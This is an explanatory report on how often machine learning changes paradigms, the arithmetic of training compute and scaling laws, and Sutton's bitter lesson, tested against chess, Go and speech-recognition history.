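# How often machine learning changes its methods, how much each change is worth, and the bitter lesson

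## What a paradigm shift is, and the basic concepts

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs acquire their abilities from data. It replaced symbolic AI, an older approach in which people wrote the rules by hand, as the dominant approach, and its own methods have kept changing since. Neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units, displaced most other machine learning methods after 2012. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that first learn to predict text and then go through further training. Researchers call the largest of these changes paradigm shifts, but they disagree about how many there have been and whether ideas or bigger computers were responsible. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit growing computation outperform methods that build in human knowledge in the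 long run, which he called the bitter lesson.

Testing the claim requires recognising shifts, which philosophy of science helps with, and quantifying progress, which the arithmetic of training helps with.

### Kuhn's account of scientific change

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a 1962 book by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he used "paradigm" broadly to mean everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments, values and metaphysics, and narrowly to mean an exemplar, a solved problem so impressive that others copy it. Newton's *Principia* and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry were both exemplars. An exemplar suggests new puzzles and ways to solve them, and it sets the standard for a good solution.

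Most of the time scientists do what Kuhn called normal science. They use familiar tools to solve puzzles they expect to be solvable, and they do not test the paradigm itself. When they find an anomaly, a result that contradicts the paradigm, they ignore it or explain it away if they can. They lose confidence in the paradigm only when especially troublesome anomalies pile up. Kuhn called that loss of confidence a crisis. A crisis ends in what he called a revolution if a rival paradigm takes over.

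Kuhn's contentious claim is that no rule dictates the choice between an old paradigm and a new one. The two camps may lack a common measure because they disagree about which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. For example, many of Newton's contemporaries thought his theory of gravity was defective because it had gravity act at a distance without explaining how. Once the theory had become the standard, Coulomb's law of electrical attraction did the same and nobody objected.

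### Where machine learning fits the account, and where it does not

Much of Kuhn's account carries over to machine learning. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) describes researchers as committed to "model-types" such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines (a method that separates categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them). Someone committed to neural networks works to extend them to new problems and, when the networks fail, may blame a shortage of data or computing power. This is close to Kuhn's puzzle-solving. AI has also had something like his anomalies. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the decline of expert systems, which applied hand-written if-then rules, to the years it took to extract those rules from human experts and to how badly large sets of rules worked together.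 Early machine learning was then limited by its reliance on people to decide which features of an image or a medical record the program should use.

The agreed exemplar is AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, an annual competition in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate in 2010 and 2011 was 25.8%. AlexNet got 16.4%, about ten points better than the runner-up, and by 2014 nearly every entry was a neural network. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) dates the paradigm shift from 2013, the year after AlexNet's win.

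The idea of a paradigm shift fits machine learning poorly in other ways too. A model-type, such as a decision tree, is not a theory, as Dotan and Milli point out, so it can't be refuted like one. Old methods also stay in use. Logistic regression, a much older statistical technique for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, is still well established in medicine, according to *From inference to prediction* (2026), although its use has grown more slowly than science as a whole while deep learning has spread through every domain. Within AI research, however, support vector machines, Bayesian networks and boosting faded rapidly after about 2014, according to Koch and Peterson, whose argument is reviewed in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). These observations can both be right, because a method can lose its place at the front of research and still be useful in hospitals.

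The larger departure from Kuhn is that machine learning has something like a common measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a benchmark as a prediction task, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Any method that produces predictions can enter. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how this let researchers rank learning algorithms by performance on the test data. Two researchers who share no assumptions about how vision works can still compare their methods by counting errors on the same photographs. Andrew Gordon Wilson, interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without such benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, given the stigma around it.

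Dotan and Milli reasonably doubt that this settles the matter. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with neural networks in the sixteen months before AlexNet, but those wins had much less effect. ImageNet's 2010 edition had 1,461,406 images, while that year's PASCAL contest, which was better established, had 19,737. Treating ImageNet as the decisive test therefore meant accepting that researchers should compare methods where data and computing power are plentiful, which is where neural networks do best. *Position* (2026) adds that a method's rank often depends on the particular test set, and that random variation between training runs can be large enough to hide a reported gain.

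Still, this is a milder problem than Kuhn's, because people who disagree about which benchmark matters can agree on which method scored highest on it. The problem bears directly on Sutton's claim, though, because a leaderboard that ranks methods by accuracy alone, and ignores how much computation they use, will tend to favour those that use the most.

### A working definition

In this report, a paradigm shift is a change in the method that most leading work in a field builds on. An improvement within that method does not count, however useful it is. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made much the same distinction in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He separated "shifting the curve", where a better design gets the same result for less money, from "shifting the paradigm", where developers change what they scale up or add a new kind of scaling.

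The word covers at least three different kinds of change, and many disputes about the number of shifts come from mixing them up.

- A new architecture changes how the network is wired. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the main recent case: it relates every part of a text to every other part.
- A new training signal changes what the model gets corrected or rewarded for, such as matching a label, predicting the next word, pleasing a human rater or reaching an answer that a program can check.
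- A new aim changes what the field is trying to build. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* puts the move from one model per task to one general system in this class. Cristianini, in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, also treats goals as part of the matter: when a field replaces the success stories that define it, its goals, methods and expectations shift together.

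A field's architecture, training signal and aim need not change together. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use a familiar architecture with a new training signal. Amodei calls this a new paradigm, but someone who counts only architectures would say there hasn't been one since the transformer. Under the working definition, a new architecture or training signal counts as a paradigm shift once most leading work has adopted it. A new aim alone does not count, because a field can change its aim without changing its methods.

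Another difference from Kuhn's revolutions, which replace a paradigm, is that a shift in machine learning can leave the older method in place. According to Amodei, developers of reasoning models start with an ordinary text-predicting model and add a second stage on top.

### What training is and what it costs

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The program works backwards through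 the formula to calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with more text.

This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model's pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, is its average loss on text it has not seen. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens (e² is about 7.4).

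Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a learned model of human preferences (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from a program that checks the answer (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 with many thousands of steps of reinforcement learning after pretraining.

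Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a handy approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Working forwards through the network takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards takes about twice as many, or 4. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared this shortcut with a detailed count for six models. The detailed count was between 1% lower and 10% higher.

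The paper's model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing a million billion operations per second would need almost nineteen years to train it.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this one:

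L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text, D. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The published values were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published graph and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the paper added to the error. The faulty fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla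 itself.

With the corrected values one can compare Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory that cost about as much compute.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

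Although the difference looks tiny, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher. The gain came mostly from dividing a similar compute budget differently between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. This is because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows algebraically. The ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run.

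More compute keeps helping, but each further tenfold increase helps less. The formula predicts that ten times the parameters and ten times the text, a hundredfold increase in compute, would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to only about 1.89.

New methods change the constants in the scaling law. If a better architecture cuts A by a fifth, the loss falls as much as it would with 1.9 times as many parameters, whatever the model's size. When a method raises α, its advantage grows with the size of the model. Compute-equivalent gain uses this kind of comparison to measure a new method by the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match it.

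Such factors are only as accurate as the fitted curves used to calculate them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in scale widened. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) extended curves fitted to four published sets of runs to 300 times the largest training compute. Among fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's, estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread reflects poor optimisation, but in an artificial example two nearly optimal fits still differed 75-fold. Estimates of a method's worth at the frontier are therefore likely to be very uncertain when they are extrapolated from small experiments.

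Pretraining loss is also a limited measure because it describes only base models. Researchers have to fall back on benchmarks to measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

Whether Sutton was right depends on how often paradigm shifts come and how much each one adds compared with the gains more computation would have brought anyway.

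## Sutton's argument for general methods

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), posted on his website on 13 March 2019, draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods win by a large margin. He had been making this case for some time. The abstract of his 2016 Fields Institute talk in Toronto, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Belongs to Search and Learning*, presents cheaper computation as the longest trend in AI.

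### The premises

Sutton starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He generalises it to a continuing exponential fall in the cost of each unit of computation.

He then claims that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant. If it were, adding their own knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to improve a system. The assumption does little harm within a single project, but over a slightly longer period, Sutton argues, "massively more computation inevitably becomes available".

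His remaining premise is that built-in knowledge helps at first, then stops helping, and finally hinders progress. Computer vision shows how this can happen. For decades researchers wrote procedures, such as SIFT and HOG, for turning an image into a list of useful features. Martin (2025) explains that these features restricted programs to the patterns their designers had anticipated. If a procedure discards some detail of the image, a program that receives only the output can't recover it, however much data and computing power it has.

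Sutton summarizes the history of AI research in four steps. Researchers first try to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because this approach beats the one researchers preferred.

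He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, which he chose as some of the most prominent examples. "Always" is a strong claim to base on four selected fields. He doesn't tally the cases in which built-in knowledge kept helping, so the essay illustrates the pattern without showing how common it is.

### Why search and learning

Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means working through the consequences of many possible actions and keeping the best. A chess program on a faster computer can examine more positions before it moves. In learning, a faster computer can train a larger system on more data or experience. The two also work together. A Go program can play against itself to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is, and then use those estimates to guide its search.

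AI researchers once called such techniques "weak methods" because they relied on general principles, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong". Sutton recalled these terms in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and said that the weak methods had "just totally won".

Synced's notes on the Toronto talk, *Richard Sutton* (2017), define a method as scalable to the extent that its performance is proportional to the computation it gets. Taken literally, this is too demanding. Even language models would fail, because their loss falls so slowly as compute grows. A more workable test is whether the method keeps improving as computation grows, and how fast.

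The same notes record a limit that is easy to miss in the essay. Supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, and Sutton's 2016 assessment of how scalable it was was "Not so much". The learning itself scaled well with neural networks, but people had to supply the labels. A learning method can therefore make use of growing computation only if its supply of data grows too.

### Why not build the knowledge in?

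Cheap computation explains why general methods improve. Sutton makes a separate argument that hand-built knowledge will always be incomplete, because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. If the complexity is endless, they will only ever write down a small part of it. Sutton concludes that they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the rest.

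This second claim doesn't depend on Moore's law. Someone could accept that computation will keep getting cheaper and still think that space or symmetry is simple enough to build in.

Sutton's own example makes the strictest form of his claim hard to accept. He observes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, which builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right. That is a symmetry, and Sutton says people should not build in symmetries. Perhaps he would like convolution removed too, but the systems he praises are better described as building in much less than as building in nothing.

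### A worked example

The essay contains no mathematics, but two simple curves show how the argument works. Let C be the available compute, as a multiple of the starting amount, and suppose that two methods have these error rates:

Hand-built method: error = 0.5 · C^(−0.05)

General method: error = C^(−0.10)

At the start C is 1, so the hand-built method has an error of 0.5 and the general method has an error of 1. The general method's error falls faster because its exponent is larger. The curves cross where 0.5 · C^(−0.05) = C^(−0.10). Multiplying both sides by 2 · C^(0.10) gives C^(0.05) = 2, so C = 2²⁰, or about a million times the starting compute.

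The last column of this table gives the hand-built method's compute-equivalent gain over the general method.

| Compute (C) | Years if compute doubles every two years | Years if it doubles every six months | Hand-built error | General error | Gain from hand-building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1,024 |
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 20 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 40 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
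| 2³⁰ (about a billion) | 60 | 15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1/32 |

A researcher with a three-year project should choose the hand-built method, because if compute doubles every two years, its error at the end of the project will be 0.47 and the general method's will be 0.90. At that rate, the general method will take decades to overtake the hand-built one, and a researcher who chose it will seem wrong until then. If compute doubles every six months, overtaking will take ten years, which is well within one career.

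If both methods had the exponent 0.05, the general method's error would be twice the hand-built method's at every level of compute, and the curves would never cross. The general method would always need about a million times more compute to match the hand-built method's error. With the original exponents, the general method still wouldn't overtake the hand-built one if compute stopped growing before the curves crossed. So, with curves like these, the lesson depends on both a difference in exponents and the growth of compute.

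The number of doublings before the crossing is the base-2 logarithm of the initial ratio of errors, divided by the gap between the exponents. Here that is 1 / 0.05 = 20. With a gap of 0.01 it would be 100 doublings, so Sutton's "long run" could last 200 years at the slower rate.

These curves leave out the plateau, since the hand-built method keeps improving forever, though slowly. If its error could never fall below 0.3 and followed 0.3 + 0.2 · C^(−0.05), it would still start at 0.5, but the general method, with its original exponent of 0.10, would overtake it after about 12 doublings instead of 20. Even if the general method's exponent were also 0.05, it would overtake after about 28 doublings. With a true plateau, then, the general method can overtake without a larger exponent, so it matters whether built-in knowledge really hits a ceiling or only slows progress.

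Sutton's argument can't logically rule out a method that combines the head start of the hand-built method with the exponent of the general one. Such a method would have error 0.5 · C^(−0.10), and at any scale the general method would need 1,024 times as much compute to match it. Whether researchers can find such combinations is an empirical question, and Sutton's answer rests on the historical record.

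### What the essay supports

People who cite the bitter lesson may mean a generalisation about the past, advice to researchers, or the claim that only computation matters. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* similarly separates a "soft" reading, that computation has historically beaten human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, that "scale is all you need". According to the post, probably not many researchers who work on language are seriously committed to the hard reading.

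The historical reading has the most support. Sutton says he bases the lesson on historical observations, and he was more modest in the interview with Patel, where he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. He also agreed with Patel's suggestion that hand-tuning can work but scales much worse than computation. This view is close to the worked example, where the hand-built method never stops improving, and milder than the essay's claim that built-in knowledge plateaus and inhibits progress.

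The essay also gives advice. Sutton writes that "we should stop trying" to find simple accounts of minds and should build in only methods of discovery. His historical examples are not enough to support this advice, which also assumes that computation will keep growing and that researchers can wait. A company that needs a working product next year may reasonably build in whatever helps. Synced's notes on the 2016 talk end with gentler advice, that researchers should find a midpoint between methods that produce results immediately and methods that produce them later.

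Sutton writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". The claim that only computation matters rests mostly on this sentence, but leveraging computation requires methods that benefit from faster computers, and somebody has to invent them. Sutton acknowledges this when he writes that computation helped once it had become available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, in *A Better Lesson*, that reducing one sort of human ingenuity can force people to use it elsewhere. That is a good objection to the idea that scale is enough, but Sutton doesn't deny the need for ingenuity; he wants researchers to apply it to search and learning.

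He also concedes that exploiting human knowledge and exploiting computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks they tend to in practice. He gives three reasons: time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to their approach, and human knowledge tends to complicate methods in ways that make them harder to scale. The first two are about how people work rather than about the methods themselves. In 2025 he repeated that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but said that it "has always turned out to be bad", and admitted that he was speculating about why. His claim that the two approaches conflict is therefore about what has tended to happen, and a few well-documented exceptions would weaken it without refuting the rest of his argument.

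The essay is vaguer about whose knowledge counts. Sutton writes about knowledge that researchers put into a system's design, which, as *The human knowledge loophole* points out, leaves out the knowledge in the training data. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, but people had to write the text that language models learn from. A language model can therefore be accurately described as a general method that exploits computation, if you look only at its design, or as an enormous transfer of human knowledge, if you look at its data. Sutton doesn't say which description matters for the lesson.

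### Earlier versions of the argument

Before Sutton, Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that AI researchers undervalued computation. He estimated that the human brain had about a million times the processing power of the computers then in use at major AI centres. He thought this gap distorted the field because researchers had to spend their effort looking for solutions that needed little computation and might not exist. He wrote that "With enough power anything will fly" and compared these researchers to people trying to design the perfect aeroplane without a decent engine.

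The price of computing was falling tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected a million dollars to buy the equivalent of a human brain within about ten years. Much later, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he complained that the computers in advanced AI and robotics systems had been stuck at the power of an insect's brain for several decades, even though computing power in general had been doubling every one to two years. This is also a weak point in Sutton's first premise, because cheaper computation helps a method only if somebody pays for more of it.

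John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, sent Moravec a sceptical reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. Moravec had said that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy called this "simply false", though he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in processing power. McCarthy was right that somebody still had to find the methods, and Sutton accepts this when he writes about finding "a means" to use computation.

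Experimental evidence came later and concerned data more than computation. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained four simple learning programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". At the time, researchers were comparing methods on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion words, and accuracy was still rising at that size. On "among" and "between", a thousand times more text cut the error rate from 18.2% to 9.8%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.09 in the amount of data.

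They also found that letting several programs vote improved accuracy when the training set was very small, added little beyond a million words, and reduced accuracy on the largest sets. This shows how a comparison at small scale can mislead, though it is only an analogy to Sutton's pattern, because voting isn't human knowledge about language. The following year Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested a related claim on a billion words. Their estimates of word frequency stabilized for many words but not all, and they concluded that the statistical model still mattered.

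Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, came closest to Sutton's claim about complexity. They argued that language has too many words and constructions for a few general rules to explain it, and that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. The simple models they had in mind were mostly huge tables of phrases and their frequencies. Neural networks have since replaced these tables, but the advice to follow the data has held up better. They also cited a project that had encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook by hand, at a cost of $10,000 a page. At that rate, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cheaper computers would have reduced that cost little, because most of it was for human labour.

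## What happened in chess, Go, speech and vision

Primary accounts of Sutton's four cases mostly support his claims about which methods eventually won. However, several of the winners contained far more human knowledge than he mentions, and the 1970s speech contest didn't go as he describes.

### Chess

A traditional chess program combines search with an evaluation function, which scores the positions where the search stops. Sutton describes the 1997 defeat of world champion Garry Kasparov as a victory for massive search over researchers who wanted programs to use human understanding of chess.

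IBM's Deep Blue, the winning machine, searched on an enormous scale. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that it had 480 custom chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. ChipTest, its 1986 ancestor, examined 50,000 a second. Hsu, one of the designers, recalled in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that he wanted to see what would happen if an older kind of chess machine ran a thousand times faster, which is very close to Sutton's idea.

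Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its chips recognised about 8,000 patterns, such as trapped bishops and exposed kings, and the team designed and weighted most of them by hand. One pattern gave a rook about half credit for standing behind its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture another. According to Campbell and colleagues, this pattern was critically important in the second game of the match. Four grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. In positions the book didn't cover, the machine gave bonuses to moves that were popular in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games.

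An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. Before the rematch, which Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, the team roughly doubled its speed. But they thought its search was already good enough, so they spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. They left the code that divided the search among the chips largely untouched, although they estimated its efficiency at only 8% to 12%. Speed and knowledge increased together, so we can't tell from the result which of them made the difference. This makes Deep Blue poor evidence against building in knowledge, although it is still good evidence for search.

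AlphaZero, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is a much better example for Sutton. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it no knowledge of chess beyond the rules (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). A neural network estimated how promising each move was and who was likely to win, and a search used these estimates to choose moves. The program played itself, beginning with random moves, and training adjusted the network's estimates to match the moves the search chose and the results of the games.

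Generating AlphaZero's training games took 5,000 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading traditional program, after four hours of training. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match didn't compare them at equal compute.

| Program | Positions searched per second | Source of its evaluation |
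|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | Mostly designed and tuned by hand |
| Stockfish, 2016 version | 70 million | Hand-made features, tuned partly by machine |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 | Learned from self-play |

Stockfish searched almost 900 times as many positions per second as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero used far more computation on each one, in addition to the computation used to train it. Sutton's "leveraging computation" includes learning as well as search, so the smaller number of positions AlphaZero searched doesn't count against his argument.

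Stockfish's developers then adopted a learned evaluation but kept their existing search. Their August 2020 post, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, describes a small neural network that scores positions within that search. The design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, which keeps it fast on ordinary processors. Even so, it roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In tests, Stockfish was still about 90 points stronger with the network on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of that size means scoring about 63% of the available points. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo points a year over the five years to version 14, so the new evaluation was worth roughly one year of average progress.

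Most of Sutton's pattern holds in chess. Researchers built in knowledge, it helped, and learned evaluation eventually beat it. The plateau is harder to find, since traditional programs improved steadily for two decades after Deep Blue, according to Silver and colleagues. Stockfish also kept the chess-specific shortcuts in its search, such as rules for skipping unpromising moves, when it switched to learned evaluation.

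### Go

Hand-built knowledge achieved much less in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found successful rules of thumb for the game because it is so subtle. By 2015 the best programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that do well. These programs reached a strong amateur level with hand-made patterns of stones guiding the simulations.

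DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks and data from human games. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move. They improved a copy of it through self-play and used the copy's games to train another network to predict the winner. The version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

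Hand-made input features raised the accuracy of AlphaGo's move predictions from 55.7% to 57.0%. That may have mattered more than it seems, because small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. The human games certainly mattered, because the network trained to imitate them was better for choosing which moves to search than a copy trained further by self-play, even though the copy won more than 80% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues suspect this was because people consider a more varied range of good moves.

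DeepMind then trained AlphaGo Zero entirely through self-play, without human games, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 100 games to 0. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network was stronger at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours. This is a small example of Sutton's pattern, in which human knowledge gives an early advantage but the general method wins later.

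That comparison is incomplete, though, because the imitator had no self-play training. AlphaGo Master is a more informative comparison because it used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. That fits Sutton's claim that human knowledge eventually gets in the way, although the two training runs may have differed in other respects.

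AlphaGo Zero also had some human knowledge built in. Its designers gave it the rules and a grid-shaped input, and they used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Sutton says people should leave out this kind of symmetry. AlphaZero left it out and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, winning 60 games to 40. The programs differed in several other ways, so the result shows that the symmetry was unnecessary, but not that it was harmful.

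Better network design also mattered a great deal. Switching to residual networks added more than 600 Elo points. This design came from image recognition and uses shortcuts to carry information past some layers. Merging the network that predicted moves with the one that predicted the winner added about 600 more. People had to come up with both ideas, although neither is knowledge about Go.

### What Go-specific knowledge was worth in KataGo

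KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives the best measurement of what built-in knowledge adds to a method that already scales. Like DeepMind's AlphaZero, it learned from random play with no human games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about 1.4 GPU-years of training, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF OpenGo used.

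Wu then ran ablations, removing one component at a time and measuring how much longer KataGo needed to train to reach the same strength.

| Component | Type | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Searching deeply on some turns and quickly on the rest | General | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the failures out of the training targets | General | 1.25 times |
| Giving the network summaries of the whole board | General | 1.60 times |
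| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and endgame rules | Go-specific | 1.55 times |

The general improvements together save a factor of about 3.6 and the Go-specific ones about 2.6, for a combined factor of 9.1. The remaining factor of about 5 has no measured cause. Wu suspects that the two-day ablation runs were too short, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the runs ended. He also attributes some of the difference to infrastructure.

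The two groups aren't clearly separate. Training a network only on who won gives it no direct information about which part of the board it evaluated wrongly. Training it to also predict who will own each point provides that information. Predicting ownership is specific to Go, but Wu thinks predicting the parts of an outcome as well as the whole would help elsewhere. By the strictest definition, only the inputs and endgame rules count as Go knowledge, and they saved a factor of 1.55.

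Sutton could reply that these savings are small. A factor of 2.6 is about 1.4 doublings of compute, so a developer whose compute doubles every two years could get the same benefit by waiting less than three years. If compute doubled every six months, the wait would be about eight months.

KataGo counts against the claim that built-in knowledge and scalable methods conflict in practice. Its Go-specific parts reduced the compute that self-play needed but did not replace self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 29 times the 513 used for an early version, and the program still had hand-engineered features. It is unclear without another ablation whether those features still help at that scale.

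Go therefore fits the pattern better than chess. Programs built on hand-coded knowledge had reached only amateur level when AlphaGo arrived, and self-play then made human games unnecessary for training. The claim that human knowledge inhibits progress has weaker support, because AlphaGo Master is evidence for it but KataGo is not.

### Speech

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a speech-understanding programme from 1971 to 1976. The agency wanted a system that could understand connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and misinterpret less than 10% of it. Processing was to take at most a few times as long as the speech itself on a computer performing 100 million instructions a second.

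Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, was a clear example of the hand-built approach. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, describes separate modules with knowledge of sounds, syllables, words, grammar and conversation. Each module wrote its guesses in a shared database called the blackboard, where other modules could extend or reject them. The system interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly.

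Sutton says that methods like this lost the DARPA competition to statistical methods that used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a sequence of unobserved states, such as parts of words. It assigns a probability to each move between states and to each sound a state can produce. The recogniser searches for the sequence of states that best explains the recording.

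The programme's best system, Harpy, doesn't fit this description. It came from the same university and had an error rate of about 5%. Hearsay-II was about as accurate but used more computation and ran 2 to 20 times more slowly. Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, explains that the design came from comparing Hearsay-I with Dragon, an early system that used a Markov network. Harpy kept a network of states like Dragon's but was less statistical, because it dropped the probabilities of moving between states. It also followed only a few of the best paths at a time, whereas Dragon searched every path.

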